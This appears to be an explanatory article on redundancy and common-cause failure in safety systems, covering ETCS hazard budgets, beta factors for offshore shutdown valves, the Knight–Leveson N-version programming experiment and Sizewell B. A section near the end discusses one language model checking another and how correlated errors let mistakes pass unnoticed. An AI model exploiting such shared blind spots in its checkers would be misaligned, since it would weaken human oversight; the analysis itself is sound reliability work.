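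Independent sources of information can make a high integrity level easier to reach. Some trains report their own length and confirm that no wagon has broken away, so that trackside equipment can determine which track is free behind them. UNISIG requires at least SIL 2 quality for the length and for the confirmation that the train is complete, but SIL 4 quality for the confirmed length that the train reports. One way to reach SIL 4 is to obtain the length and the confirmation fully independently of each other. The same logic applies when the levels of two independent protection systems are added.

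### Two channels and the time to find a fault

A single electronic channel can hardly achieve a rate as low as 10^-9 dangerous failures an hour. Signalling computers therefore often have two channels that check each other, so a hazard arises only if the second channel fails before the first failure is detected.

Suppose channel A fails dangerously λA times an hour, and the system takes an average of tA hours to detect the fault and make it safe, for example by stopping the train. The probability that channel B fails during that time is about λB × tA, so this sequence occurs λA × λB × tA times an hour. Channel B may also fail before channel A. Adding the two sequences gives:

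hazard rate ≈ λA × λB × (tA + tB)

The formula assumes that the channels fail independently and that a second failure within the detection time is unlikely. Multiplying two hourly rates gives a number per hour squared, so the formula also multiplies by the detection time to give an hourly rate. For the pressure vessel, each layer's failure probability already accounted for detection time through the interval between proof tests.

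Let each channel fail 10^-5 times an hour, or about once in 11 years. If the system detects a fault and makes it safe in one hour, the result is:

10^-5 × 10^-5 × (1 + 1) = 2 × 10^-10 per hour

This is less than a third of the share for ETCS on-board functions. If detection takes 1,000 hours, the result is:

10^-5 × 10^-5 × (1,000 + 1,000) = 2 × 10^-7 per hour

The hazard rate of the same two channels is now 300 times that share and falls in the SIL 2 band. A detection time of 1,000 hours is plausible, because a fault that only shows up in a test every 12 weeks stays hidden for about that long on average.

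The system could take about 3.3 hours to detect a failed channel before exceeding the on-board share. If it took 1,000 hours, each channel would have to fail some 32 times less often, or about once in 360 years, to bring the hazard rate back to 2 × 10^-10. Comparing the channels' outputs more often would probably be far cheaper than building such reliable hardware. An allocation that gives each channel a failure rate but no detection time is therefore incomplete, because a supplier could meet both rates and still exceed the target hazard rate by a factor of hundreds.

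UNISIG assumes that a failed balise receiver stays out of action for one hour on average while the train is on a line without ETCS. At 10^-7 failures an hour, the receiver would be out of action on roughly one in 10 million arrivals at an ETCS line. UNISIG also assumes that a driver fails to verify the changeover once in 1,000 times. The two failures would then coincide about 10^-10 times per arrival, or 10^-10 times an hour if the train enters an ETCS line once an hour. If the receiver stayed out of action for 24 hours instead, the rate would be about 2.4 × 10^-9 an hour, more than the total tolerable hazard rate for ETCS.

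For a balise group that trains can't detect, the assumed time is 24 hours. UNISIG makes an exception for temporary speed restrictions, because at least two groups announce each one. If the groups fail independently, one can stay broken for much longer than a restriction normally lasts. But the railway has to check whether a single event could disable both groups, such as a maintenance machine damaging them on the same run.

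Fast detection doesn't protect against a failure that disables both channels at once, because no working channel is left to detect it. If one failure in a hundred did this, the pair in the example would fail together 10^-7 times an hour, which is 500 times the rate calculated for one-hour detection.

### What the hazard rate leaves out

The definition of the core hazard refers to the speed and distance "as advised to ETCS". So if an engineer enters 160 km/h for a curve that is safe only at 80, and the train obeys, the core hazard has not occurred, even if the train derails. UNISIG's 2009 edition required data preparation to match the quality of a SIL 4 system. The 2023 edition asks for a quality "appropriate to the required safety level" and leaves each railway to work out how critical the data are. More generally, according to iESM's guidance on railway safety, safety integrity depends on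 defining the right requirements.

The THR also excludes faults in operating rules and mistakes by drivers, signallers and maintenance staff that ETCS was not meant to catch. Where ETCS protects against a human error, or a driver might notice a technical fault, the analysis includes a probability that the person makes the error or misses the fault. UNISIG uses 0.001 for a simple action covered by training, 0.01 for recognising an obvious malfunction and 0.1 for recognising a less obvious one. For a more complex or urgent situation without training or procedures, it uses 0.2 to 0.9. UNISIG describes these numbers as a compromise between national views and between high-speed and conventional railways, so they are much less authoritative than the precision of the final rates suggests.

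Human error can easily dominate the total risk. In a mode called staff responsible, the driver has to observe stopping points with only limited help from ETCS. If a driver makes one such decision every 1,000 hours and gets it wrong once in 1,000 times, the error rate is 10^-6 an hour, or 500 times the total for ETCS. Not every error leads to an accident, but making the equipment ten times more reliable would barely change the overall risk on such a line. UNISIG leaves each railway to show that its rules and staff training are good enough in every operating mode.

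The budget also excludes some technical failures. Brake failures are outside it because the brakes belong to the train, although ETCS can command them. UNISIG sets no target for lost or delayed radio messages because these depend on the quality of the local radio network. It expects each railway to deal with them through acknowledgements and monitoring of the radio link. It also gives no rate for forged messages, since nobody can estimate how often someone will attack the system. It accepts a cryptographic code as protection against them, provided the operator can show that it keeps the keys secret.

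The targets also assume a one-hour reference journey, covering 80 km on a conventional line or 260 km on a high-speed line, with particular numbers of starts, balise messages and transitions between signalling systems. A line that differs greatly from these assumptions can exceed the tolerable hazard rate even if every piece of equipment meets its target, and the railway may then need extra protection outside ETCS.

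## Offshore shutdown equipment and failures with a shared cause

A signalling computer can detect a failed channel within an hour, but a stuck shutdown valve on an offshore platform may go unnoticed until the next yearly test. Designers therefore sometimes put two valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow. For example, each valve might have a hidden dangerous failure rate of 2 × 10^-6 per hour, or about one failure every 57 years, and a crew might test both valves once a year.

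By the approximation λτ/2, one valve alone has a PFDavg of 0.0088. If the two fail independently, the pair has a PFDavg of about 0.0001, which is 86 times better. If a tenth of each valve's failures also disable the other valve, the figure is 0.00096, only nine times better than a single valve. The formula is:

PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The beta factor, β, is the share of a valve's dangerous failures that also disable its partner. It splits the failure rate λ into (1 − β)λ for failures that affect one valve and βλ for failures that affect both.

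The first term covers two separate failures. At a time t after the test, each valve has failed on its own with a probability of about (1 − β)λt. The probability that both have done so is the square of this, and the average of t² over the test interval τ is τ²/3. The second term covers shared failures. Against these the pair is no better than one valve with a failure rate of βλ, so the single-valve formula applies. With a beta of 10%, the terms are:

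(0.9 × 0.01752)²/3 = 0.000083

0.1 × 0.01752/2 = 0.000876

The second term accounts for more than 90% of the total. A pair of valves is at most 1/β times as reliable as a single valve, however rarely the valves fail separately.

| Beta factor | PFDavg of the pair | Gain over one valve | Share due to common causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 86 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.00019 | 47 | 47% |
| 5% | 0.00053 | 17 | 83% |
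| 10% | 0.00096 | 9 | 91% |
| 20% | 0.0018 | 5 | 96% |
| 40% | 0.0035 | 2.5 | 99% |

Common causes limit the benefit of adding a third valve. If the valves failed independently, it would lower the PFDavg from 0.0001 to about 0.0000013. In the simplest version of the beta model, a common cause disables every valve, so a third valve does not change the second term. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), a handbook from the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, allows for causes that disable only some of the components. It halves beta when one working component out of three is enough, which would give the three valves a PFDavg of about 0.00044. It doubles beta when two of the three must work, because the failure of any of three different pairs disables the function.

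The short formula omits repair time and the faults detected by the equipment's own diagnostics. The full version in IEC 61508-6, which the 61508 Association used for its valve pair, includes both. The omissions make little difference if crews repair detected faults within days, but some Norwegian facilities left them unrepaired for several weeks.

### Choosing beta

In the example, a common cause would disable the pair about once in 570 years, so no plant can measure beta from one pair of valves. Engineers instead estimate it with a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions in IEC 61508-6. The questions cover physical separation, diversity of technology and maintenance staff, design maturity, failure analysis, procedures, training and safety culture, environmental control, and environmental testing. Each yes earns points, and the total gives a beta between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves,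 or between 0.5% and 5% for logic.

*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), also from SINTEF, is the main source of field data on these values in the oil and gas industry. Hauge and colleagues find the IEC checklist too insensitive, because engineers usually have to improve several answers before beta changes. Moving two valves further apart, for example, may not lower it. Some questions are also hard to answer during design, before anyone has written the maintenance procedures.

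The upper limit of 10% may matter more. Humphreys's 1987 checklist, an ancestor of this one, allowed values up to 30%. Hauge and colleagues think that 30% may be too high for modern equipment, but that 10% may be too low for some facilities and several types of component. According to the 61508 Association, engineers typically take the most conservative values without a proper evaluation. Even those values are not conservative if the limit is too low.

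### Twelve thousand maintenance records

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities, offshore and onshore, covering three to four years at each. SINTEF held meetings of three to five days to go through the notifications with each facility's specialists in automation, process and mechanical equipment, who could often add missing details. The group then looked for components of the same type that had failed from the same cause at about the same time, usually on the same test.

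Of the 795 hidden dangerous failures found in the equipment types below, 211, or about a quarter, were part of a common-cause event. The suggested betas are below that fraction but at least twice the values in SINTEF's 2013 handbook, which were based mostly on expert judgement and nuclear industry figures.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Beta in 2013 handbook | Beta suggested in 2015 |
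|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Relief valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

The records on level transmitters show why the suggested beta is not simply the share of failures in common-cause events. Of 54 failures, 13 (24%) occurred in three such events, which involved nine, two and two transmitters. But the event with nine transmitters accounts for most of this figure, and the nine did not necessarily belong to the same safety function. If each event counts as only two failures, 6 of 47 failures are common-cause failures, or 13%.

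The team gave most weight to the third estimate, the probability that a particular neighbour fails when one transmitter does. The team assumed that transmitters came in groups of nine, the size of the largest event, so each of the 54 failed transmitters had eight neighbours, or 432 in all. In the largest event, nine transmitters each had eight failed neighbours, and in the two smaller events, four transmitters each had one. In total, 76 of the 432 neighbours had failed, or 18%. If the team had assumed groups of 20, the same records would have given 7%, close to the old handbook value.

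The second estimate doesn't depend on group size, and it is still above the old value for every equipment type. It is 10% for shutdown valves and 36% for fire dampers. But all three estimates include components in different safety functions that failed together, which probably makes them too high for a single redundant pair. The team also left out repeats of the same fault in a later test interval, which lowers the estimates. The evidence that 5% was too low for valves is fairly good, but the estimates aren't precise enough to give much weight to the difference between 12% and, say, 9%.

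Averages also hide large differences between facilities. For shutdown valves, the estimated beta ranged from 5% at one facility to 40% at another. The example pair would have a PFDavg of 0.00053 with a beta of 5% and 0.0035, almost seven times as high, with a beta of 40%.

Ottermo and colleagues used the same study to update the handbook's betas in 2021. For level transmitters they use 10%, between the 6% of 2013 and the 15% suggested in 2015. Although the new beta is below the suggested 15%, the rate of common-cause failures (βλ) rose more than threefold from the 2013 edition, because beta increased and the observed rate of hidden failures in level transmitters (λ) more than doubled.

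Engineers also need to take β and λ from compatible sources. The handbook's failure rates include failures caused by mistakes in design, installation and maintenance, whereas manufacturers' rates often leave out those caused by errors in installation and operation. Hauge and colleagues report that rates from the two sources can differ by more than a factor of ten for the same equipment. If an engineer applied the field β of 12% to a manufacturer's rate of 2 × 10^-7, the common-cause term for the example pair would be 0.0001 instead of 0.001, because the manufacturer's rate would exclude most of the failures that β was meant to count.

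### What the valves had in common

Most of the shared failures in the Norwegian records were systematic. Badly designed hydraulic connections made 19 shutdown valves close too slowly. Eleven others failed to close because someone had installed a type that opens on a fault instead of one that closes. Another six valves had a design unsuited to their use and degraded immediately. On one facility, all the valves on the risers (the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed) closed at normal pressure but not at low pressure, when the safety function required them to close. The cause was an oxidised gasket and a creased spring.

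Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of the common-cause problem in shutdown valves to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% to the environment. For pressure transmitters, design accounts for only 25% and maintenance for 40%. These shares depend partly on judgement, because many events had several causes and many notifications included no cause.

The missing causes are themselves a safety problem. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test, and a maintenance record mentioned stiff shafts and a need for lubrication. Two years later the same six failed again, and no one investigated further. Crews also ran slow valves several times until they closed fast enough, then returned them to service. If a shared fault slowed two valves, both then pass the test with the fault still present.

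Hardly any of this would appear in a calculation that treats failures as wear. The beta model accounts for it by assuming that mistakes will keep producing shared failures at about the past rate. That may be reasonable for a large population of valves under similar management, but it is little help in predicting failures in a particular pair that someone has just specified wrongly. Identical software, as in the Ariane 5's two inertial units, is the extreme case. According to VTT, the Finnish research centre, analysts typically set beta to 1 for it.

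### Shared causes across layers

The beta factor covers shared failures within one protection layer, such as both valves of a shutdown function failing from the same cause. The multiplication rule does not account for causes that disable two layers at once, such as the frost that froze both a sensing line and a relief valve.

For the illustrative pressure vessel, the relief valve has a failure probability of 0.01 and the shutdown function 0.005, so the rule gives a probability of 0.00005 that both fail. If 5% of the shutdown function's failures came from a cause that also disabled the relief valve, the probability of both failing would be about 0.0003, and the vessel would burst about six times as often as the company tolerates. The 5% is an assumption. SINTEF's count doesn't provide a measured figure, because it covered only failures within one type of equipment. An error that disabled a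 valve and a gas detector on the same day would not have counted as a common-cause event.

Norwegian regulations require "sufficient independence between barriers" on petroleum facilities but don't quantify it. Hauge and colleagues point out that companies increasingly use instrumented systems for several barriers, including some that compensate for equipment too weak to withstand the full pressure. These systems tend to use similar technology, operate in the same surroundings and follow the same maintenance practices.

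Some of these connections are physical and easier to find. During a fire at one facility, several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly. They all drew hydraulic power from one unit, which a crew had recently overhauled and flushed, and air had probably remained in the lines. SINTEF recommends modelling such a unit as a separate component instead of including it in beta. If two layers use the unit, a fault tree that includes it shows that both can fail together, whereas a separate beta for each layer's valves treats the layers as independent.

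A shared air supply can also be enough for any one valve but not for all of them. At another facility, leaking tubing left too little air pressure for ten blowdown valves, which release gas from sections of the plant in an emergency. The valves would have had to open one after another, and the air would have run out before they had emptied every section.

### Separating the equipment

A common-cause failure needs a root cause, such as sand in the gas, and a coupling factor, such as two similar valves in the same stretch of pipe. A sand filter addresses the root cause, and moving one of the valves removes the coupling factor. Operators can't prevent snow or sea spray, so they have to protect the equipment through shelter, heating and separation.

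Relief valve records suggest that location matters. Of 11 common-cause events, seven involved valves near each other that failed at the same time for no recorded reason, and two more involved neighbouring valves that had rusted. Placing the valves farther apart would probably have prevented some of these events. It would not have helped with the 11 shutdown valves of the wrong type, which would have failed to close anywhere on the platform.

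Redundant instruments often have to measure the same thing, which limits how fully they can be separated. Two pressure transmitters on one vessel can have separate connections, so that sand or ice in one doesn't block the other, but both still measure the pressure in that vessel.

### Using different technology

Nine level transmitters in the Norwegian records gave wrong readings because their measuring principle was unsuitable for the vessel. Another transmitter of the same kind would also have been wrong, but one that worked on a different principle might have given the correct level. Hauge and colleagues see a strong case for using different principles to measure level, because changes in the density or composition of the liquid can cause errors in one kind of instrument and not another. They expect diversity to help less with valves and pressure transmitters, whose performance depends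 less on operating conditions.

The more kinds of device a facility has, the less often each technician works on any one of them, which makes maintenance mistakes more likely. Adding a second technology for diversity can therefore reduce shared design faults while making each device somewhat less reliable.

Diversity also gives no protection against a wrong assumption about the process. Four flow transmitters failed because the real flow in the line was lower than the designers had expected. A different kind of transmitter ordered for the same expected flow could have failed for the same reason. Experiments have directly tested whether diversity works better for software, where teams can write separate programs for the same task.

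### Staggering the tests

If a crew tests both valves on the same day once a year, a shared failure stays hidden for six months on average. If the crew still tests each valve once a year but six months apart, it tests one of them every six months, so a failure that has disabled both lasts three months on average before the crew repairs one valve and the pair works again. This halves the common-cause term for the example pair, from 0.000876 to 0.000438.

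The term for separate failures also falls, by 37.5%, because the valves no longer reach their least reliable point together. With the same number of tests, the PFDavg of the pair becomes about 0.00049 instead of 0.00096, which is one-eighteenth of the figure for one valve.

The calculation assumes that the crew removes the fault and doesn't just free the valve. When one valve fails its test, the crew should check the other straight away, because the pair otherwise depends on a single valve for the next six months. Staggering the tests also has a benefit that the formula leaves out. If a technician misunderstands an adjustment in January, someone may notice the mistake before the technician repeats it on the second valve in July.

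### Using different crews

Two fire dampers in SINTEF's records failed because someone had mounted their actuators wrongly, probably in the same job. Such an error is less likely to affect both components if a different person works on the second one or checks the work.

Other records show that using independent crews does not always prevent a shared error. Flame detectors failed on two facilities because crews at both lacked the right training and did not understand the small switches that set the detection range. At another facility, a faulty test procedure led to wrongly calibrated gas detectors, and a second crew following it would probably have repeated the error. A company that wants independent crews therefore also has to check their training and the source of their instructions.

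Hauge and colleagues include staggered tests and diverse staff in their list of defences, but their example checklist for shutdown valves has no separate question about either. The checklist gives each possible cause a weight based on the field data and multiplies it by a score for the defence against that cause. The score is 3 for no defence, 1 for an average one, 0.5 for an above-average one and 0.1 for one with a documented, strong effect. In the example, the products add up to 0.79, which lowers beta from 12% to 9.5%.

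For the example pair, this lowers the PFDavg from 0.0011 to 0.00092 and moves it from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The valves are unchanged, and the scores are the judgement of whoever fills in the checklist. If that person rates two or three defences too generously, the pair can reach SIL 3 on paper without being any safer.

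## The Knight–Leveson experiment on separately written programs

From the late 1970s, engineers developed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program for the same task, a computer runs all the programs on the same input, and a voter selects the majority answer. The teams work from the same specification, so their programs can share its faults, but many engineers hoped the teams would have little else in common. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

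By the mid-1980s, Airbus relied on two separately written programs for the slats and flaps of the A310. Swedish State Railways ran two for signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Some proponents of this approach argued that voting on the programs' outputs would allow each program to be less reliable, and one suggested buying programs by mail order from hobbyists.

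In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, from an aerospace company, was a simple missile defence problem. Each program took up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

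Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered the students' questions only by electronic mail to avoid accidentally giving hints in conversation. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment, because a common set would have filtered out the mistakes that several programs shared.

They then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the output with that of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results, including the intermediate ones, differed from the reference. Each case stood for an unusual radar event. If such an event occurred every ten minutes, the million cases would represent about twenty years of use.

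### How often the programs failed together

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed 0.07% of the cases, and the worst failed just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the individual failure rates would give about 127 such cases, roughly a tenth as many. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

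The gap is far wider for larger groups. If the programs failed independently, three or more would fail together about once in two million cases. This happened 704 times in one million cases, and in two of those cases eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both Virginia and Irvine, so shared teachers and blind spots within one university do not explain the result. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on every one of those cases. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same case.

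Most pairs did much better. The published counts imply that an average pair failed together on 13 cases in a million. If one program failed a case, another picked at random also failed it just under 2% of the time. That corresponds to a beta factor of about 2%, compared with the 12% that SINTEF suggests for shutdown valves. This average understates how often the other programs failed together, because a single program accounts for half of all the failures and mostly failed alone. When the Virginia program with 323 failures failed a case, its Irvine counterpart always failed it too.

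Voting still helped. The average group of three programs gave a wrong majority in about 0.004% of cases, some 18 times less often than the average single program failed. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about one in a million, more than 30 times lower. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. This matters because a manager who commissions three programs gets one particular group, not the average.

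### The mistakes that several programmers made

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the 27 programs, and about half involved two or more programs. The unshared faults they describe are ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, and others used the wrong index for an array.

The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but with limited precision the two comparisons can give different answers in borderline cases. Another shared fault involved three points on a straight line. The angle at one of the points is then either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer overlooked one of these possibilities. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did.

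Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second to a poor grasp of geometry. Neither came from an ambiguous specification. Even the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program that had several faults in common with others. Compilers and routine tests may remove mostly unshared faults, which would leave a higher proportion of shared faults in the finished programs.

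Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults in more detail and found that apparently different logical errors still produced correlated failures. Some inputs are special cases that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution, so programmers can make mistakes at different steps and their programs still fail on the same input. The researchers concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would probably do little to prevent correlated failures.

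### The dispute over the method

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a "casual programming process", that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow different solutions. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults in the Virginia and Irvine programs.

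Knight and Leveson explained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that the acceptance test came on top of the students' own testing and served only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. They added that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. In one of those experiments, the average program failed 27% of its test cases, although they conceded that the cases may have been unusually hard.

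Knight and Leveson's better argument is that the six-language experiment had counted identical faults. A voter compares only outputs, so the relevant test is whether programs fail on the same input, and the UCLA group had not published that analysis. Knight and Leveson also thought the UCLA programs had less room to differ than their own, because the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, while theirs stated only what the program had to do.

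One reasonable objection was that two programs can both fail a case by getting different intermediate results wrong, so a voter that compares the 241 results one by one could still find a correct majority for each. Knight and Leveson repeated the vote this way and got the same outcome as before.

The strongest support for their finding comes from a separate experiment led by NASA, in which 20 programs written by teams from four universities also did not fail independently. The teams used a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part in the experiment.

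Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their particular problem, and they accepted that professional programmers might produce different results. They objected to relying on N-version programming for ultra-high reliability, such as the 10^-9 failures an hour required of critical systems in airliners. Littlewood and colleagues find that, in every controlled experiment they know of, systems with several programs were more reliable on average than single programs. But the experiments do not show whether N-version programming is worth the money, because spending the same amount on one program might have achieved more.

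### Why separate work is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written in complete isolation could fail on the same inputs. Their model starts from all the programs that programmers might write for a task. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on x. Later authors call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

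Suppose a developer picks two programs at random. On any given input the two fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². The users of the system don't know which input will come next, so this probability has to be averaged over all inputs. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives:

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

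Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that a program has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input, and that it never fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001 of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in a million. The first program fails only on hard inputs, and on those the second has a 10% chance of failing, compared with 0.1% across all inputs.

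The average failure rate reveals nothing about the variance. In each row below, a single program fails once in 1,000 runs:

| Share of inputs that are hard | Chance that a hard input defeats a program | Both of two programs fail | Gain from the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

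The figures apply to a system that is safe if either program works, such as a shutdown system in which each program can close its own valve. A majority vote among three programs helps less. If 1% of inputs are hard and each program has a 10% chance of failing on any of them, at least two of the three fail on 2.8% of the hard inputs. The vote then goes wrong about once in 3,600 runs, which is less than four times better than a single program.

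Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring the probability of failure below 10^-9, if each program fails twice in 10,000 runs. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough. Under a distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable, in which no input causes more than a tenth of programs to fail, the system would need 17. Adding programs can also make failure more likely. On an input that causes 60% of programs to fail, a single program has a 60% chance of failing, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as the number of programs grows.

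The results from the 27 programs fit this account. Squaring their average failure rate gives about half a joint failure per million cases for a pair, but the average pair had 13. Under the model, the variance accounts for about 96% of the joint failures.

Similar reasoning applies to hardware. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of two similar emergency cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood also questions whether beta stays constant as components improve. If developers mostly remove faults that affect only one program, each program gets better while the rate of joint failures hardly changes, so beta rises. The evidence either way was thin, but applying a beta measured on mediocre software to very good software would be risky.

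### Choosing methods that fail on different inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the programs come from the same population. A manager can instead make one team use a different language, design method or kind of testing, so that different inputs are hard for each team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to cover this. Each method, A and B, has its own difficulty function, and the result becomes:

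P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance can be negative. If inputs that are hard for method A tend to be easy for method B, the pair fails together less often than independence predicts.

In the example above, suppose each method has its own hard 1% of inputs. If the two sets don't overlap, the programs never fail together. If a tenth of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, they fail together once in 100,000 runs. That is a tenth of the rate for two programs written by the same method, but ten times the rate expected if failures were independent. The joint failure rate would be lower than under independence only if the two methods shared fewer than one in a hundred of their hard inputs.

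Littlewood and colleagues report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight–Leveson data. The pair found a negative correlation only in data from a different experiment, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Littlewood and colleagues think nobody could yet justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They have the same doubt about systems that use different sensors and principles, such as the Sizewell B reactor's two protection systems, at least for failures caused by design mistakes.

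A different method can also produce less reliable programs. If B's programs failed on one input in five, independently of A's, an A program and a B program would fail together twice in 10,000 runs, twice as often as two A programs. Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 for another reason. It would have had to restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Diverse software would have protected against coding mistakes but weakened protection against specification mistakes, which more programs written to the same wrong specification cannot catch.

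### When one language model checks another

Large language models have made extra programs easy to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, describes how people have begun to generate many versions from one specification. Eckhardt and Lee's model suits this case unusually well because repeated answers from one language model are random draws from a fixed distribution, whereas random choice from a population of programs is an idealisation for human teams. An input that is hard for the language model is hard for every version it writes.

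Using several models would help more if they made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were correlated, and substantially more so for models with the same developer or base architecture. The correlation was also substantially higher for accurate models, so models seem to converge on the same mistakes as they improve.

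The questions may explain part of this. Some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, as acknowledged in the study, and better models may choose those more often. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Knight and Leveson measured how often two programs failed on the same case. A high rate of identical mistakes therefore doesn't show how often two models fail together, which is the figure needed for a risk calculation.

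But identical mistakes matter a great deal when one model judges another's work, because there is no disagreement to alert anyone to the error. Knight and Leveson warned of the same problem in software testing, where some engineers proposed running two programs on huge numbers of inputs and accepting the output whenever the two agreed.

Suppose one model answers 1 question in 20 wrongly, and a second model that checks its answers misses 1 in 10 wrong answers on a general test set. Multiplying these rates gives 1 undetected error in 200 answers. But if the second model misses half of the first model's mistakes, because the same questions are hard for both, the rate is 1 in 40. Only testing the second model on mistakes the first model actually makes can show which figure is right.

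A more accurate checking model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them may coincide with those of the model it checks. A checking model with a different architecture, built by another developer, is probably safer, although programs written separately at Virginia and Irvine still had failures in common.

Running the first model's code against tests is a more distinct kind of check, but its value depends on who writes the tests. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They suggest that people who write test data are likely to make the same mistakes as the programmers. A model that omits the 180-degree case from its program may well omit it from its tests.

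## Sizewell B and the limits on claims for software

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, started up in 1995 as the first reactor in Britain with a computerised primary safety system. When sensors detect a fault, this primary protection system shuts the reactor down and keeps it safe afterwards. Its four channels run identical copies of the program, and two of the four must agree on each action. This protects against a worn-out part in one channel, but a mistake in the program would affect all four at once, just as a software error affected both inertial units on the Ariane 5.

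Nuclear Electric, which owned the station, also installed a secondary protection system that did not use a computer. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the primary system protects against all faults and the secondary only against "the less unlikely" ones.

### The figures for the two systems

In *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for the government's nuclear safety advisers, Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) give Sizewell B's required failure probabilities as 10^-3 per demand for the computer and 10^-4 for the hard-wired system. The hard-wired system, which was simpler and had narrower coverage, had to be ten times as reliable as the computer.

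In 1991 the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the regulator at the time, judged that software could support a claim of about 10^-4 if it met a demanding list of conditions. It thought that nobody could practicably demonstrate 10^-5 with the techniques then available.

The safety case could rest on a failure probability of 10^-3 because the plant could tolerate a less reliable computer. Analysts can vary the computer's assumed failure probability in the plant's risk analysis and see how far it can rise before the total risk becomes intolerable. At Sizewell B, the total risk hardly changed over a certain range of failure probabilities because the plant had other safeguards. The inspectorate wanted evidence aimed at a higher reliability than the minimum the plant could tolerate, to leave a margin for anything the evidence missed.

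Some invented frequencies show how the two figures work together. Suppose a fault occurs once a year and both systems protect against it. If they fail independently, the reactor goes unprotected this often:

1 × 10^-3 × 10^-4 = 10^-7 a year

A fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, and that only the computer covers, gives the same result:

10^-4 × 10^-3 = 10^-7 a year

It can therefore be reasonable to leave rare faults to the computer alone, provided that the engineers know which faults are rare.

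The calculation for the common fault assumes that the two systems fail independently. If one in a hundred of the computer's failures coincided with a failure of the secondary system, the result would be 10^-5, a hundred times as high as under independence. Littlewood and colleagues therefore base the case for a hard-wired back-up on its simplicity, because a very simple system may be free of some kinds of design fault. Where both systems use software, they suggest assuming, in view of the Knight–Leveson results, that the second reduces the probability of failure by little more than a factor of ten.

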